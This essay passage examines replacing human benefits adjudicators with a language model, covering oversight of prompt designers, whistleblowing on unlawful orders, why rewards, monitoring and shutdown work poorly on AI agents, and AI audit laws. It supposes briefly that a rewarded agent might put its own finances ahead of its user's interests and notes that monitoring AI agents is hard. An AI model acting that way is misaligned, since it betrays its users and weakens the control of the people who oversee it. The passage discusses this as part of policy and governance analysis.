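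The agency therefore needs to supervise these six designers much more closely than it supervised any six adjudicators. A lawyer could approve each change to the instructions, and the agency could record who asked for it and why. A full-time checker for each designer, at an illustrative $200,000 a year, would cost $1.2 million a year in total, more than three times the cost of the audit. The agency would still have little control over the supplier, whose training affects how the model interprets a word like "reasonable".

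Bovens and Zouridis suggest that parliaments review how software translates the law, and that agencies put their decision trees online. They also recommend hardship clauses, which let people ask for an exception when the rules produce a plainly unjust result. Publication would help less with a language model, because a citizen can follow a decision tree to its end but can't work out from a model's written instructions what it will do with a particular claim.

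### Would anyone refuse an unlawful order?

Some people value a large workforce because its members can refuse to do wrong. Suppose a minister illegally orders the agency to reject claims from a town that voted for the opposition. If humans decided the claims, hundreds of them might have to know about the order. If 1,000 knew, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, somebody almost certainly would. If the six designers could carry out the order by editing the model's instructions, the chance that any of them would report it would be about 6%.

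Refusing to take part is less powerful than reporting. One report can expose the whole scheme, but if 1% of adjudicators refuse, the other 99% can still reject the claims.

Many people also obey harmful instructions. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers followed instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum level. Officials don't decide independently, either. They share managers and worry about their pensions, so if the agency punishes the first person who objects, the rest may keep quiet. In Michigan, some staff were reluctant to accuse claimants of fraud, but staff using the same rules as MiDAS still made thousands of wrong findings.

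A model might also refuse the minister's order if its developer trained it to. But if one copy complies, the others probably will too. One advantage of software is that an instruction naming the town could stay in the system's records for years. This protects claimants only if someone outside the minister's control can read those records. The agency could give an independent inspector access to them and protect any designer who reports an unlawful instruction.

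### Why it is hard to hold an AI agent to account

Employers have traditionally controlled staff with rewards, supervision and the threat of dismissal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines why these methods work poorly on AI agents.

Rewards work because people want things for themselves. An adjudicator who hopes for promotion has a reason to be careful, but an AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money. A developer could try to make it care, but it might then put its own finances ahead of its user's interests, which is the problem rewards are supposed to solve. Kolt adds that agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. For example, a bonus wouldn't help a model that can't interpret a seasonal worker's payslips.

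Monitoring is difficult because agents can work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, and may act in ways nobody predicted. People also struggle to check a system whose purpose is to outperform them. Other AI agents could do some of the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways. Somebody also still has to act on the problems that monitoring finds.

Punishment does little to deter an AI agent, because the agent doesn't by default value its money, freedom or reputation. Its owner can shut it down, but this may be very disruptive if people depend on it. With human adjudicators, the hypothetical agency could dismiss one and still have 999. If it switched off its model, the 65 people who hear appeals could decide only about 5,400 of the 83,000 claims that arrive each month. An agency with no other way to pay people may keep using a model that it knows is faulty.

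Kolt writes mainly about agents that pursue open-ended goals, such as making money online. A model that decides benefit claims is easier to monitor, because reviewers can check a sample of its decisions. Punishing a model remains a problem, and the practical answer is to make people and companies bear the consequences.

For example, the agency's contract could make the supplier pay $500 for every wrong decision above a 5% error rate. The hidden fault in the earlier example caused 93,600 mistakes, so the supplier would owe $21.8 million. These figures are illustrative, but a penalty like this would give the supplier a strong reason to find the fault first. The supplier might blame the agency's instructions, so the two sides would need to agree in advance how to establish the cause. A named official should also have the authority to stop the system and answer for a decision not to.

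### What the law requires

New laws that require "AI audits" may not address whether a benefits decision is right. Some apply to the companies that develop the most capable models, and others to particular systems that make decisions about people.

Illinois passed the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an outside party audit their compliance every year from 2028. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what a developer's safety framework must cover, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. A developer could pass this audit while an Illinois agency used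 its model to refuse thousands of qualified claimants.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, also concerns developers and is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates the software that employers use to screen job candidates. Employers must notify candidates, have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, and publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. The law doesn't require anyone to test whether the software picks good employees.

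The city has enforced the law weakly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Rejected candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer used, so the low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

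Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth argue in Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation* that regulators should have confidential access to companies' models, so that they can run their own tests continually instead of waiting for a scandal. Financial regulators already receive similarly sensitive data about trades. Kearns and Roth concede that most agencies lack the technical staff for this, and that an audit of one algorithm may miss problems that arise from interactions between companies. For example, one study found that Google showed science and technology job advertisements to men more often than to women, partly because other advertisers paid more to reach women.

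The European Union's AI Act goes further than New York's law. It classes many systems used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Their providers must test them, keep records, design them so that people can oversee them, and monitor them after they go on sale. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But providers assess their own compliance for most of these systems, so the Act generally doesn't require an independent audit.

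The Act also expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Green cites evidence that this bias persists even when people are trained and told to check the system, so an agency could follow the rule while its reviewers miss most of the mistakes. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to delay them until December 2027 for systems of this kind.
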